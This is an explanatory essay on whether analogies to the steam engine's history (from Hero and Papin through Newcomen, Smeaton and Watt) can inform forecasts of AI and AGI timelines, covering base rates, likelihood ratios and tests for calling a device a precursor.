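# Analogies between the history of technologies and the progress of AI: boiling water, steam engines and the reasoning of hindsight

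## What the comparison claims

A technology-history analogy is an argument that artificial intelligence (AI) will develop in some respect as an earlier technology did, because the two are alike in other respects. People use such arguments when they disagree about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Writers have drawn analogies to aviation, rocketry, electric power, nuclear fission and steam. Analogies to steam can support either side of the disagreement.

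A sceptic can compare today's AI systems to kettles. People boiled water for thousands of years and saw the steam rattle the lid, but they had not begun to build a steam engine, and a hotter fire or a bigger pot would not have brought them any closer. On this view, today's systems are very good at what they do but are not the beginnings of AGI. Some people do hold the view that this analogy illustrates. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems that stand between present systems and AGI: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. According to the post, large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next) have made no progress on any of them.

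The steam analogy is also used to make the opposite argument, starting from a machine that worked. Roots of Progress (2024), a newsletter about the history of technology, describes a hypothetical observer who looks at Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, a pump for draining mines, and announces that engines will drive factories, ships and carriages and make horses obsolete. The observer would have been right, but might have been surprised to find farmers still ploughing with horses two hundred years later.

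Both stories are fair to steam, and they don't contradict each other. The quarrel is over which of them describes AI today.

### Why people argue this way

In his 2024 essay *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans suggests that conversations about AGI keep turning to analogies because nobody has a theory of general intelligence to calculate with. He prefers the analogy of the Apollo programme because of how it differs from AI. Apollo's engineers had a theory of gravity and knew how far away the Moon was, and Isaac Newton could in principle have checked their calculations. With AI, Evans writes, we can see progress, but nobody knows why language models work as well as they do, how much they can improve, or how far they are from AGI.

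The roboticist Rodney Brooks also uses the Moon, and much more confidently. He says AI is roughly where aircraft were in 1910, when they were crude, dangerous and about to transform the world in ways nobody could guess. But he says human-level intelligence "lies on the Moon", and that improving the present basic architecture will not get anyone there. His claim is clear, but it depends on a distance that Evans says nobody has measured. If Brooks had placed human-level intelligence across the Atlantic instead, the same comparison with aircraft would have supported the opposite forecast.

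In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) go further than Evans. They sort the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it, and conclude that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about how history and technological change work. If they are right, knowing how a language model works does not by itself qualify anyone to say which stage in the history of steam it resembles.

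### The parts of the argument

In every technology-history analogy, someone claims that a source case (the older technology) is like a target case (the AI systems under discussion) in some way, and draws a conclusion about the target from that likeness. The likeness is relevant to the conclusion only if the shared feature helped cause the outcome in the source case.

True likenesses are easy to find, but they may be irrelevant to the question being asked. Newcomen's engine burned a great deal of fuel for the work it did, and large AI models are also expensive to run. That likeness is relevant to where people will first find the machine worth its cost (for Newcomen, at coal mines, where fuel was cheap), but not to whether AI can learn to plan.

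*Language processing in humans and computers* (2024), a course text on language models, points out that people engineered steam engines for nearly 2,000 years before scientists explained how heat turns into work. That count must start from the steam devices of antiquity. People are also building language models before scientists have explained how they work. The comparison is good evidence that people can build a useful machine without a theory of it. But the text also offers as reassurance, perhaps half in jest, that steam engines "did not exterminate their creators" even though the creators did not understand them. Steam engines could not have exterminated anybody, understood or not, so their history is no evidence about the safety of a machine that might be able to.

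A comparison between AI and an earlier technology needs to describe the AI as carefully as the earlier technology. Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* repeats a comparison from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, in which "AI" is like the word "vehicle" in a language with no other noun for bicycles, container ships or nuclear submarines. Almost nothing that is true of one of these is true of all of them. A sceptic thinking of a chatbot from 2023 and an enthusiast thinking of this month's coding agent can argue at length about steam engines without disagreeing about AI.

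The target of the analogy is AI as it stood in late November 2026. Three American companies had released new flagship models within ten days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65. These systems do more than produce text. For example, OpenAI's assistants can build and test an app on one computer while their user keeps coding on another (ETV Bharat, *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding*, 2026). On 20 November an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture about where the zeros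 of a certain function lie. The announcement alone does not show that other mathematicians have checked the proof.

The dispute that followed shows how hard the target is to define. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived but did not identify the model he meant, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. Readers quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) objected that driverless cars already carry paying customers and that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training.

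The term "AGI" has the same problem. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said without qualification that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The society then looked for tests itself, including ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar environments where it has to work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it, and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models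 have made no progress on generalization, unless the test measures something else. But that score does not make Astra an AGI under a definition that covers most intellectual tasks.

### Four different conclusions

Even if the analogy is sound and both cases are clear, it still has to be established what follows from it. People who argue from the steam engine tend to conflate four conclusions.

One claim is that the later capability is possible at all. Some philosophers deny this for AI. Fisher and Severini cite John Searle and Colin McGinn, who hold that intelligence comes only from biological evolution and so can't be engineered. Evans knows of no law of physics that rules AGI out. The history of technology doesn't help much to settle the question, since the success of one machine is no evidence that a quite different machine can exist.

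A separate conclusion is that the present approach will lead to humanlike AI. Many sceptics reject this while accepting that such AI is possible. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* reports that the researcher Melanie Mitchell does not deny that AI might someday understand as people do. The article still casts doubt on language models as the basis for that understanding, because they start from language and try to abstract concepts from it, while babies learn concepts first and language afterwards. The kettle analogy is also an argument about whether the present approach will succeed.

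In 2021 a reader of Scott Alexander's blog complained that enthusiasts use sleight of hand to make all AI progress seem to lie "on some sort of line that ends in AGI". Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that he does think the path is pretty straight. Human brains are much like bigger rat brains, and even share something with insect brains, so it looks as if a basic working brain becomes intelligent when it grows. He argued that AI systems are made in a similar way, by taking a general ability to learn, pointing it at a problem, and supplying a lot of data. This method had already produced essays, music and pictures without a separate breakthrough for each. He made an exception for motivation and attention, which he thought most likely to need a really new idea. His argument rests on anatomy and AI's own record, not on the history of other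 technologies, and its weak point is the assumption that artificial learning systems share whatever makes bigger brains more intelligent.

Even if the present approach won't reach AGI, it doesn't follow that AGI is a long way off, though sceptics often infer one from the other. Alexander attacks this inference in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). If AGI needs a new paradigm, meaning a new basic technical approach, the question is how big a change it needs and how long such changes take. He lists six landmarks on the road to current language models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the models of 2024 that reason at length before answering. Three of them fall between 2017 and 2024, but the list also contains a 43-year gap, between 1967 and 2010, which sceptics can cite in their favour. Neither side can infer a date just from the fact that something is missing.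 *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* calls the time needed to solve its six problems hard to predict, because progress in basic science is hard to predict.

The last conclusion is about how soon the capability will matter in ordinary life once it exists. The 1712 observer got this wrong, and it is the point Roots of Progress wants the comparison to make. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so the newsletter guesses that the transition to an "intelligence age" will take decades, even though each transition has been faster than the one before. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used much the same sequence of ages to show that such changes are natural rather than slow. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that his account makes AGI simply the next step in a series that has been unfolding for millennia, and so obscures the human choices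 along the way.

The difference between how fast AI improves and how much effect it has is clearest when someone puts numbers on both. Commenters at Astral Codex Ten argued over a forecast that gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defining AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. On one commenter's reading, the forecaster also gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. Together, these imply a 12.5% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and AI does half of knowledge work within the following decade. The total chance of reaching that level by the late 2030s would be somewhat higher, since AGI could arrive later but be adopted faster. The commenter wanted to bet on the forecast, with employment figures as the measure.

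That willingness to bet contrasts with the view of Fisher and Severini, who hold that the basic questions in this debate are "not liable to scientific proof". They may well be right about whether a machine can truly be intelligent. But if a forecast defines what it predicts and gives a year, anyone can see whether it fails.

### Base rates and the weight of evidence

Forecasters' standard tools for quantifying a vague historical comparison include reference classes and base rates. A reference class is the set of past cases they reason from, and the base rate is how often the outcome of interest occurs in that set.

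Evans writes that every few decades since 1946, a wave of excitement about thinking machines has ended in disappointment. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Evans doesn't use the term, but these waves form a reference class, in which the base rate of AGI is zero. He says that experts' past errors are a reason to hesitate but don't prove that they are wrong now. A further problem is that every invention has only failures on record until it first succeeds, so a reference class of earlier attempts at the same thing always gives reason to doubt the next one.

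Alexander, in the 2021 exchange, starts from a different reference class, roughly that of fast-moving technologies with clever people and billions of dollars behind them. His starting point is therefore about even odds on AGI, which he calls "the stupidest possible prior". He would not give even odds to faster-than-light travel, which seems physically impossible, or to slower starships, which hardly anyone is working on. His reader had asked why the chance of AGI should not be millionths of a percent, and the gap between that figure and even odds comes almost entirely from the choice of class.

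A base rate is only where one starts. To move from it one needs a likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Take some invented figures. Of 100 ambitious research programmes, 20 reach their goal by the approach they began with and 80 do not. An impressive early demonstration occurs in 18 of the 20 successes (90%) and in 48 of the 80 failures (60%). The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Somebody who knows only that a programme has produced such a demonstration is looking at one of 66 programmes, of which 18 succeed, so the chance of success has risen from 20% to about 27%. In terms of odds, the rule is

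new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

which here gives 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, the same 27%. Nine successes in ten had a demonstration like this, and yet seeing one barely shifts the forecast, because failures produce them nearly as often.

A kettle boils whether or not anyone is about to invent an engine, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the forecast. Newcomen's pump is evidence, because it could not exist in a world where nobody could harness steam. Its ratio depends on the hypothesis, and is enormous for "steam can do useful work" but close to 1 for "horses will be gone in fifty years". LeCun's retort to Musk works the same way. He can accept the mathematics and still hold that a system could produce it without most of the abilities a teenager uses to drive.

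## From boiling water to a working engine

About sixteen centuries passed between the steam devices of antiquity and Newcomen's pump, and for many of those centuries people tried to make heat do work. They used steam to blow on fires and hot air to run fountains, and they drew up plans for draining mines. Newcomen's engine, which finally drained the mines, got its force from the weight of the air, and people could not have learned about that weight by boiling more water.

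### Steam that pushes

Heating and cooling a gas can both move water. Air or steam expands as it heats up and pushes on whatever is next to it. As it cools, air shrinks and steam turns back into water, and whatever is next to it moves in to fill the space. The historian Anton Howes, in *The origins of the steam engine*, finds both effects in an experiment that Philo of Byzantium described in the third century BC. Heating the air in a sealed vessel drove water up a tube, and cooling it drew the water back.

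In the first century, Hero of Alexandria used the same effects for spectacle. In one of his designs, a fire on an altar opened the doors of a temple. Hot air pushed water into a hanging bucket, and the sinking bucket pulled a rope. His best-known device is the aeolipile, a hollow ball that spins as steam escapes through bent nozzles. The British Library's *Ancient steam engines* credits Greek engineers with inventing the steam engine more than 1,500 years before James Watt. The University of Houston's *The Power of Air and Steam* calls Hero's ball a whirligig that gave no usable power.

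In *Why Wasn't the Steam Engine Invented Earlier?* Howes describes a kind of aeolipile much more common than the spinning ball, a metal vessel with a long narrow spout that craftsmen used as a blowtorch for bending glass and working fine metal. The Ottoman scientist Taqi ad-Din proposed in 1551 to aim the jet at a small turbine and turn a roasting spit, and Giovanni Branca proposed in 1629 to crush powders the same way. The sceptic's picture of people idly watching a lid rattle is therefore a bit unfair. People were already using steam, and some had industrial uses in mind, but a jet from a weak boiler could only do light jobs.

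Steam must be at higher pressure to push harder. By 1606 the Spanish military engineer Jerónimo de Ayanz had designed a pump that used steam from a boiler to force mine water up a pipe. The gunmaker Kaspar Kalthoff and the Marquess of Worcester worked on similar machines in England in the following decades. None of these machines came into wide use.

### The discovery that air has weight

Cooling turned out to matter more. In 1615 Salomon de Caus, a French engineer, described a fountain of copper vessels that spouted when the sun heated them and refilled from a cistern as they cooled at night. He wanted to make fountains and automatic music, and he explained the refilling by saying that nature abhors a vacuum. Kalthoff in the late 1630s and William Petty in 1649 tried to raise water on a much larger scale by condensing steam in a closed vessel. According to Howes, both hoped to drain mines,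 and both found that suction could not raise water more than about 34 feet.

Giovanni Battista Baliani had met the same limit in 1630 with a copper siphon and written to Galileo about it. Galileo thought that a column of water broke under its own weight, like a rope. In 1644 Evangelista Torricelli and Vincenzo Viviani repeated the experiment with mercury. Torricelli proposed that the atmosphere pushed the liquid up, rather than something pulling it, and could push only until the column weighed as much as the air. In modern units, the air presses with 14.7 pounds on every square inch, enough to support a column of water 33.9 feet tall.

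That explained why the pumps failed and pointed to a source of force. Air presses on both sides of everything, so people normally don't notice it. If the air is removed from one side, the pressure on the other side can do work. Otto von Guericke, the inventor of the air pump, was pumping the air out from under a piston by 1654, and in 1672 he published an account of lifting some 1,200 kilograms this way. But somebody had to work the pump, so he gained nothing overall. Christiaan Huygens tried to clear the cylinder by exploding gunpowder in it, which drove air out through valves but left residue.

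Denis Papin, Huygens's former assistant, used steam. In a design he published in 1690, water boils in the bottom of a cylinder and the steam lifts a piston. When the steam cools, it condenses to about 1/1,600 of its volume, and atmospheric pressure pushes the piston down. By 1698 Papin was writing to Leibniz that his invention could do many things besides raise water, and *How Innovation Works* reports that he already had steamboats in mind. Steamboats came about a century later. Papin's own cylinder heated and cooled so slowly that it could make only three or four strokes a minute.

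### Savery's pump

In 1698, Thomas Savery patented the first steam machine that people bought in any number. It had no piston. Steam filled a vessel, cold water poured over the outside condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed mine water up into the vessel. Fresh steam at high pressure then forced that water further up. Savery's machine combined de Caus's suction with de Ayanz's push, whether or not he knew of both men.

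*Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam* (Carr, 2011) works out the figures for the engine that Savery set up in London to impress customers. It raised 52 gallons a minute through 58 feet, or 0.85 horsepower. Each 2.3 feet that the steam pushes the water up requires another pound per square inch in the boiler, so forcing water up 230 feet would have taken about 100 pounds per square inch. Savery had to contain that pressure with beaten copper and solder, reportedly without a relief valve. APS's *July 2, 1698* (2018) notes that the engines tended to explode.

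In a 1702 book addressed to mine owners, Savery complained that many of them thought his engine "a useless sort of a project". He predicted that the engine would double or treble the mining trade within a few years. Those owners were right about his engine, which probably never drained a mine. But it would have been wrong to conclude that steam could never drain mines, because Newcomen's engine did so in 1712.

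Savery's patent also covered "occasioning motion", and he hoped to turn mills by pumping water onto a water-wheel. From about 1750 some manufacturers did this. Others used his engine for fountains, marshes and saltworks, where the water did not have to be raised very high. At least five of his engines were still running in France in 1833.

### Newcomen's engine, stage by stage

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, spent about ten years on his engine before he set one to work near Birmingham in 1712. Like Savery, he wanted to drain mines. How much he took from Savery is unclear. According to APS, Savery hired him to forge an engine and let him make a copy, but Howes reports a claim that Newcomen knew nothing of Savery's machine. Eugene Ferguson, in *The Origins of the Steam Engine*, traces the two designs to different lines of work, and the differences between the machines support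 this. Unlike Savery's, Newcomen's engine has a piston, needs almost no steam pressure, and keeps the steam away from the mine water.

The engine was a large seesaw. From one end of a pivoted beam hung the pump rods, which ran down into the mine. From the other end hung a piston in an upright cylinder, open to the air at the top. Each stroke went like this:

1. The boiler under the cylinder lets in steam at slightly more than atmospheric pressure. With the pressure now about equal above and below the piston, the heavy pump rods sink and pull the piston up.
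2. The steam valve shuts.
3. A jet of cold water sprays into the cylinder and condenses the steam, which leaves a partial vacuum.
4. The atmosphere pushes the piston down. This is the working stroke: the beam tips, and the pump rods come up with their load of water.
5. Steam enters again, the spent water drains away, any air escapes through a small "snifting" valve, and the cycle starts over.

Ferguson gives the first cylinder a diameter of 21 inches and a stroke of more than six feet. The area of the piston was therefore

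π × 10.5² ≈ 346 square inches,

and with a perfect vacuum below it the atmosphere would have pushed down with

346 × 14.7 ≈ 5,090 pounds.

The effective vacuum was only half an atmosphere, so the engine actually lifted about a ton and a quarter (346 square inches × 7.35 pounds per square inch ≈ 2,540 pounds). At 14 strokes a minute, that works out to about six horsepower. The University of Houston gives five and a half horsepower for an engine that raised about 130 gallons a minute from a depth of 150 feet.

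The engine lost half the force mainly because warm water gives off vapour. By Carr's figures, even at 125°F the vapour in a closed vessel exerts a pressure of 1.94 pounds per square inch. At around 180°F it exerts half an atmosphere, and a cylinder that was full of steam at 212°F two seconds earlier doesn't cool much below 180°F. Air also leaked in past the piston and came in dissolved in the spray. Newcomen could have improved the vacuum by spraying in more cold water, but then he would have had to burn more coal to reheat the cylinder for the next stroke.

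Most of the engine's parts had precedents. Papin's published design included a piston and condensing steam. Ferguson thinks we should assume Newcomen knew of it, though no document shows that he did. The boiler probably came from brewing. Newcomen's own major improvement was to spray cooling water inside the cylinder instead of cooling it from outside, which raised the speed to 12 or 14 strokes a minute. Marten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who knew the engines, reported that this began as an accident. Cooling water leaked into an experimental cylinder, and the piston came down so hard that it broke its chain and smashed the bottom of the cylinder. If this is true, Newcomen still had to work out what had happened from the damage.

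People at the time could soon see that the engine worked. The Hopkin Thomas Project quotes a London Gazette notice of August 1716 that lists engines running in four counties. It was much harder to foresee that the same machine would one day turn wheels, because Newcomen's beam could only pull, in jerks. Even John Smeaton, perhaps the best engineer of the next generation, rejected the crank and flywheel as impractical shortly before other people made them work. For about fifty years engineers kept the basic design and made it bigger, eventually with cylinders seven feet across and well over 100 horsepower. Anyone judging by that record in 1760 would have forecast larger and larger pumps.

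### What Smeaton measured and what Watt saved

The historical measure of a steam engine's efficiency is its duty, the number of pounds of water it lifts one foot for each bushel of coal it burns. *The Development of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari and Verbong, 2001) takes a bushel as 84 pounds and gives the Newcomen engine, as Smeaton improved it, a duty of 7 to 10 million. A popular account in The New Atlantis gives Newcomen-style engines "between five and nine thousand pounds", which is too low by a factor of a thousand. At a duty of 9,000, the small engine of 1712 would have burned nearly a ton of coal a minute.

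The weight of a bushel is a smaller problem. William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* puts a bushel of Welsh coal at about 94 pounds. Measuring an engine with that bushel gives a duty 12% higher than measuring it with the lighter bushel, so small differences between published figures mean little.

In 1769 Smeaton surveyed fifteen engines around Newcastle to find out which were good and why. Converted into duty, his results averaged 5.59 million, and the best engine did more than twice as well as the worst. *Smeaton vs Watt* (Masterton, 2024) reports that he then built an experimental engine at home and ran 130 tests on it, changing one thing at a time. By 1772 he had an engine with a duty of 9.45 million, almost double what others had achieved, without altering Newcomen's principle.

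In 1774, Smeaton also tested a Savery engine, which burned 336 pounds of coal in four hours while raising 100 cubic feet of water a minute through 14 feet. Its duty was about 5.2 million, close to the Newcastle average. The comparison favors the Savery engine, which was a late model with an easy job, but it suggests that fuel savings were not why mines adopted Newcomen's engine. Newcomen's engine could safely pump from the bottom of a deep shaft, since its pump rods could be as long as the shaft required.

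In 1763 Glasgow College asked James Watt, its instrument maker, to repair a small model of a Newcomen engine that stopped after a few strokes. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* recounts his reasoning that the model's cylinder walls were too thick for its size, so each stroke used several times the cylinder's volume in steam, mostly to heat the metal. Full-sized engines had the same fault in a milder form.

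Watt also noticed that a little steam heated a surprising amount of water. He ran steam from a kettle into cold well water until the water boiled, and found that its volume had grown by only a sixth. One pound of steam had brought six pounds of water to the boil. If the well water started at about 50°F, each pound of steam had given up 6 × 162 = 972 BTU as it condensed, almost exactly the modern value. Steam that condenses on a cold cylinder wall therefore wastes far more heat than its temperature suggests.

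If Watt's cylinder stayed hot, the condensed water boiled again under the low pressure and spoiled the vacuum, but if it cooled properly, the next charge of steam had to heat it again. In 1765 he saw that steam would rush into any empty vessel connected to the cylinder and could condense there. The cylinder could then stay hot while the second vessel, the condenser, stayed cold. Watt later said the idea came to him on a Sunday walk on Glasgow Green, but he told that story in 1813, and one of his listeners did not publish it until 1859.

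Watt patented the condenser in 1769 but did not have a satisfactory full-sized engine until 1775, because the piston leaked whatever he sealed it with, including horse dung. John Wilkinson solved the problem with a new way of boring iron cylinders that was accurate to within the thickness of a shilling. Watt could probably have had a working engine earlier if he had accepted Newcomen's water seal and some loss of efficiency.

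The table shows the gain from each improvement. The coal column gives the bushels needed to lift a million gallons of water 100 feet, calculated from the duty.

| Engines | Duty (millions) | Coal (bushels) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcastle, average of fifteen, 1769 | 5.59 | 179 | *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* |
| Two engines at Poldice, Cornwall, 1778 | 7.04 | 142 | *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* |
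| Smeaton's improved engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 106 | Nuvolari and Verbong |
| Watt's first pumping engines | 18 | 56 | Nuvolari and Verbong |
| Watt's mature design | 26 | 38 | Nuvolari and Verbong |

The size of this improvement depends on which earlier engine is used as the baseline. *The Cornish Pumping Engine* reports that seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall averaged 19.6 million in 1793, which is 2.8 times the Poldice figure but only about twice Smeaton's. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had a reason to prefer the Poldice baseline, because they charged mines a third of what they saved on coal compared with an ordinary engine. Watt admitted in a letter to Smeaton that "our own interest makes us except your improved engines".

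The fuel saving mattered most where coal was expensive. Copper and tin mines in Cornwall had to ship their coal from Wales, and Boulton and Watt built 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. Fuel was cheap at coal mines, so the old engines remained a sensible purchase there. Ferguson cites a study that found Boulton and Watt supplied only about a third of the steam engines built in Britain while their patent lasted.

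### High pressure comes back

Newcomen had avoided high pressure, and Watt's engines used very little. Around 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States returned to it and built engines in which steam pushed the piston hard enough that they needed no condenser. The idea was old, but boilers could now withstand the pressure. Trevithick's pumping engine of 1812 combined high-pressure steam with Watt's condenser. He considered it a small demonstration and did not patent it, so other Cornish engineers were free to copy it.

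They also knew how well the copies did, because from 1811 the mine managers published the duty of their engines every month. In 1816 an engine by Arthur Woolf reached 56 million. Woolf used the steam twice, first at high pressure in a small cylinder and then at low pressure in a large one, which is called compounding. He couldn't repeat the result reliably. In a trial in 1824 his type of engine reached 40 million, against 42 million for a simpler, cheaper engine of Trevithick's type, and Woolf went back to the simpler design. A Cornish mine owner had good reason to dismiss compounding, but engineers in the Netherlands adopted it, and it returned to England after 1845.

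Jonathan Hornblower built a compound engine as early as 1781 but came into conflict with Watt's patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800. Nuvolari and Verbong conclude that the patent badly slowed innovation in steam. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, disagrees, using new archival evidence to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license. The disagreement matters for estimating a natural speed of progress from the history of steam, because the patent may account for some of the slow years. Kitsikopoulos (2017) uses a large set of fuel-consumption figures in *British engineering skills in the age of steam* and finds that engineering skill improved over the eighteenth century, but not steadily.

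### How much the science contributed

Historians have long remarked that the steam engine did more for science than science did for the steam engine. Cohen (2009), in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, disagrees. He argues that Newcomen's machine relied on making an empty space and letting the atmosphere do work on it, an idea no earlier civilization had. The idea goes against common sense, and even a gifted craftsman would not have stumbled on it. Ferguson agrees that the work from Galileo to Papin was indispensable.

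Howes used to tell the story this way too, but de Caus's fountain made him doubt it. The fountain raised water by cooling almost three decades before Torricelli's experiment, and de Caus believed that a vacuum was impossible. Howes thinks somebody could have got from the fountain to a pump like Savery's, and from Savery's pump to an engine like Newcomen's, without any theory of air pressure.

The fountain shows that people could use suction without understanding it. Going from a vessel that sucks up water to a piston that pulls a beam was harder, and the only route anyone is known to have taken went through the work of von Guericke, Huygens and Papin. Howes may be right that another route existed, but de Caus's readers had about eighty years to find it before Savery's patent and did not produce a piston engine.

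The argument about Watt concerns latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it boils without getting any hotter. Joseph Black, a professor at Glasgow and a friend of Watt's, had discovered it, and he suggested that Watt's improvement of the engine had come from this discovery. Watt politely denied this in *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*. He listed what he had known before Black explained latent heat to him, including that cold bodies condense steam and that water boils at a low temperature in a vacuum. Watt had his reputation as an inventor to protect, so his denial should be treated with some caution. But even his list includes a laboratory result, since the experiments on boiling in a vacuum were William Cullen's. His measurement with the kettle was also experimental physics, whoever thought of it first.

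Watt did not have a general theory of how heat becomes work. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes the improvements after him as incremental and empirical, and Ferguson dates a clear understanding of the engine's thermodynamics to around 1860. So *Language processing in humans and computers* is right about heat when it says that people built steam engines before they could explain them. But by 1712 anyone who had followed the work on air pressure could have explained what pushed Newcomen's piston down and calculated the most force it could exert.

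## Tests for a real precursor

Of all the devices that came before Newcomen's engine, Hero's spinning ball looks most like an engine and Torricelli's tube of mercury looks least like one. Yet the route to Newcomen's piston ran through the mercury. Calling an early step a precursor takes more than a likeness, and people who use the word may have any of four tests in mind:

- Descent: did the makers of the later device learn from the early step? The evidence is in letters, notebooks, patents and records of who worked for whom.
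- Retention: does the later device still contain the early step, either as a part or as a working principle? To find out, one compares the insides of the two machines.
- Dependence: would the later device have come later, or never, without the early step? This needs evidence about other routes and about who else was close.
- Prediction: should the early step have raised a contemporary's estimate of the chance of the later device? This needs a record of how often similar steps led nowhere.

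A step is a precursor only if later makers built on it, which is the test of descent. A step that fails this test can still be good evidence of what is coming.

### What later machines inherit

In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the historian George Basalla argued that new artefacts always derive from older ones, even when, according to legend, an inventor thought of them from nothing. One of his cases is Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793. Lemley, a law professor, points out in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011) that people in Africa and Asia had used gins of some kind for thousands of years. He also cites a study of 157 inventions which found that they largely extended existing knowledge.

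The economist W. Brian Arthur explains in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that new technologies are combinations of existing ones, and that each new one can then become a component of others. For example, engineers combined the triode (a vacuum tube with three electrodes) with other circuit parts to make an amplifier, then used amplifiers to make oscillators, and oscillators to make better radio transmitters and receivers.

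The parts often come from machines built for quite different purposes. *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* (Weber, 2021), a history of automation for the Computer History Museum, describes Gutenberg's printing press as a modified wine press. Telegraph switches later controlled giant dynamos and then became the basis of the digital computer.

Punched cards have an even longer history, starting in 1725, when Basile Bouchon controlled a loom with a wide punched paper tape. Jacques de Vaucanson and Joseph Marie Jacquard developed the design into a commercial success, and Jacquard replaced the fragile tape with stiff cards sewn together. Charles Babbage then planned to use the same kind of cards in his Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he never built. Later, tabulating machines used punched cards and tape, as did computers into the 1970s.

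Babbage's punched cards clearly descend from Jacquard's loom. But computer makers took their cards from office tabulators. Herman Hollerith, who built the tabulators for the American census of 1890, said he got the idea from railway conductors, who punched a rough description of each passenger into the ticket. He may have known about looms as well, but the line from Jacquard to the computer is less direct than museum displays make it look.

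The result of the retention test depends on the date, since a computer of 1965 came with a card reader and a laptop doesn't. The loom still passes if we say the laptop retains the idea of machine-readable instructions, but that idea is older than the loom. Weber traces it to the pegged cylinders that controlled water clocks in Baghdad by the eighth century. A more abstract description lets more steps pass the test, so passing means less.

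Vacuum tubes raise the same difficulty. Lee de Forest made the first triode in 1906, and engineers used such tubes in radios and on long-distance telephone lines. The designers of ENIAC, an American computer finished in 1945, used about 18,000 tubes as fast switches. By the early 1960s most new computers used transistors instead. A laptop therefore contains no tubes, although its designers inherited the practice of computing with electronic switches from people who used tubes.

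A technology can pass both the descent and retention tests without making its successor foreseeable. Newcomen probably took his boiler from brewing, so the brewer's copper passes both, but nobody could have foreseen a mine pump by studying brewing.

### How much depended on any one step

To claim that one technology depended on an earlier one is to claim something about what would have happened without the earlier one. *Progression of the Inevitable* acknowledges that only re-running history could prove that the same inventions would arise again. It offers three kinds of evidence instead, one of which is that several people have often made the same invention independently.

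In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of independent inventions, with 148 cases. Kelly (2010) quotes their examples of the steamboat, with five claimants, and the electric railway, with six. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. Lemley adds that Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the patent office on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell, and concludes that two or more independent teams arrive at almost every significant invention at about the same time.

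Some invented figures show what this does to dependence. Suppose that six teams are working separately on an electric railway, that each alone would take ten years on average, and that its chance of success is the same every year. The first success then comes after an average of

10 / 6 ≈ 1.7 years.

With one team gone, the invention comes after 10 / 5 = 2 years, about four months later than with all six. But all six teams need an electric motor, and none can succeed until someone has invented one. Simultaneous invention therefore weakens the claim that progress depended on any one of the rivals, but not the claim that it depended on what they all needed. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* describes discoveries as "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem.

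The list can't show how common simultaneous invention is, because it includes only cases where it happened. A list of inventions that only one person made would not help much either, since nobody needs to reinvent something everyone already knows about. The compilers also had to decide when two inventions were the same. They credit both Kant and Laplace with the nebular hypothesis, the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Laplace worked it out in more scientific detail.

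IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) argues from patents and court decisions that Lemley has the facts wrong about some of his own examples, including Edison, the Wright brothers and Watt. Lemley is plainly right that Watt did not originate the steam engine, but dependence is the narrower question of whether somebody else would soon have built a separate condenser.

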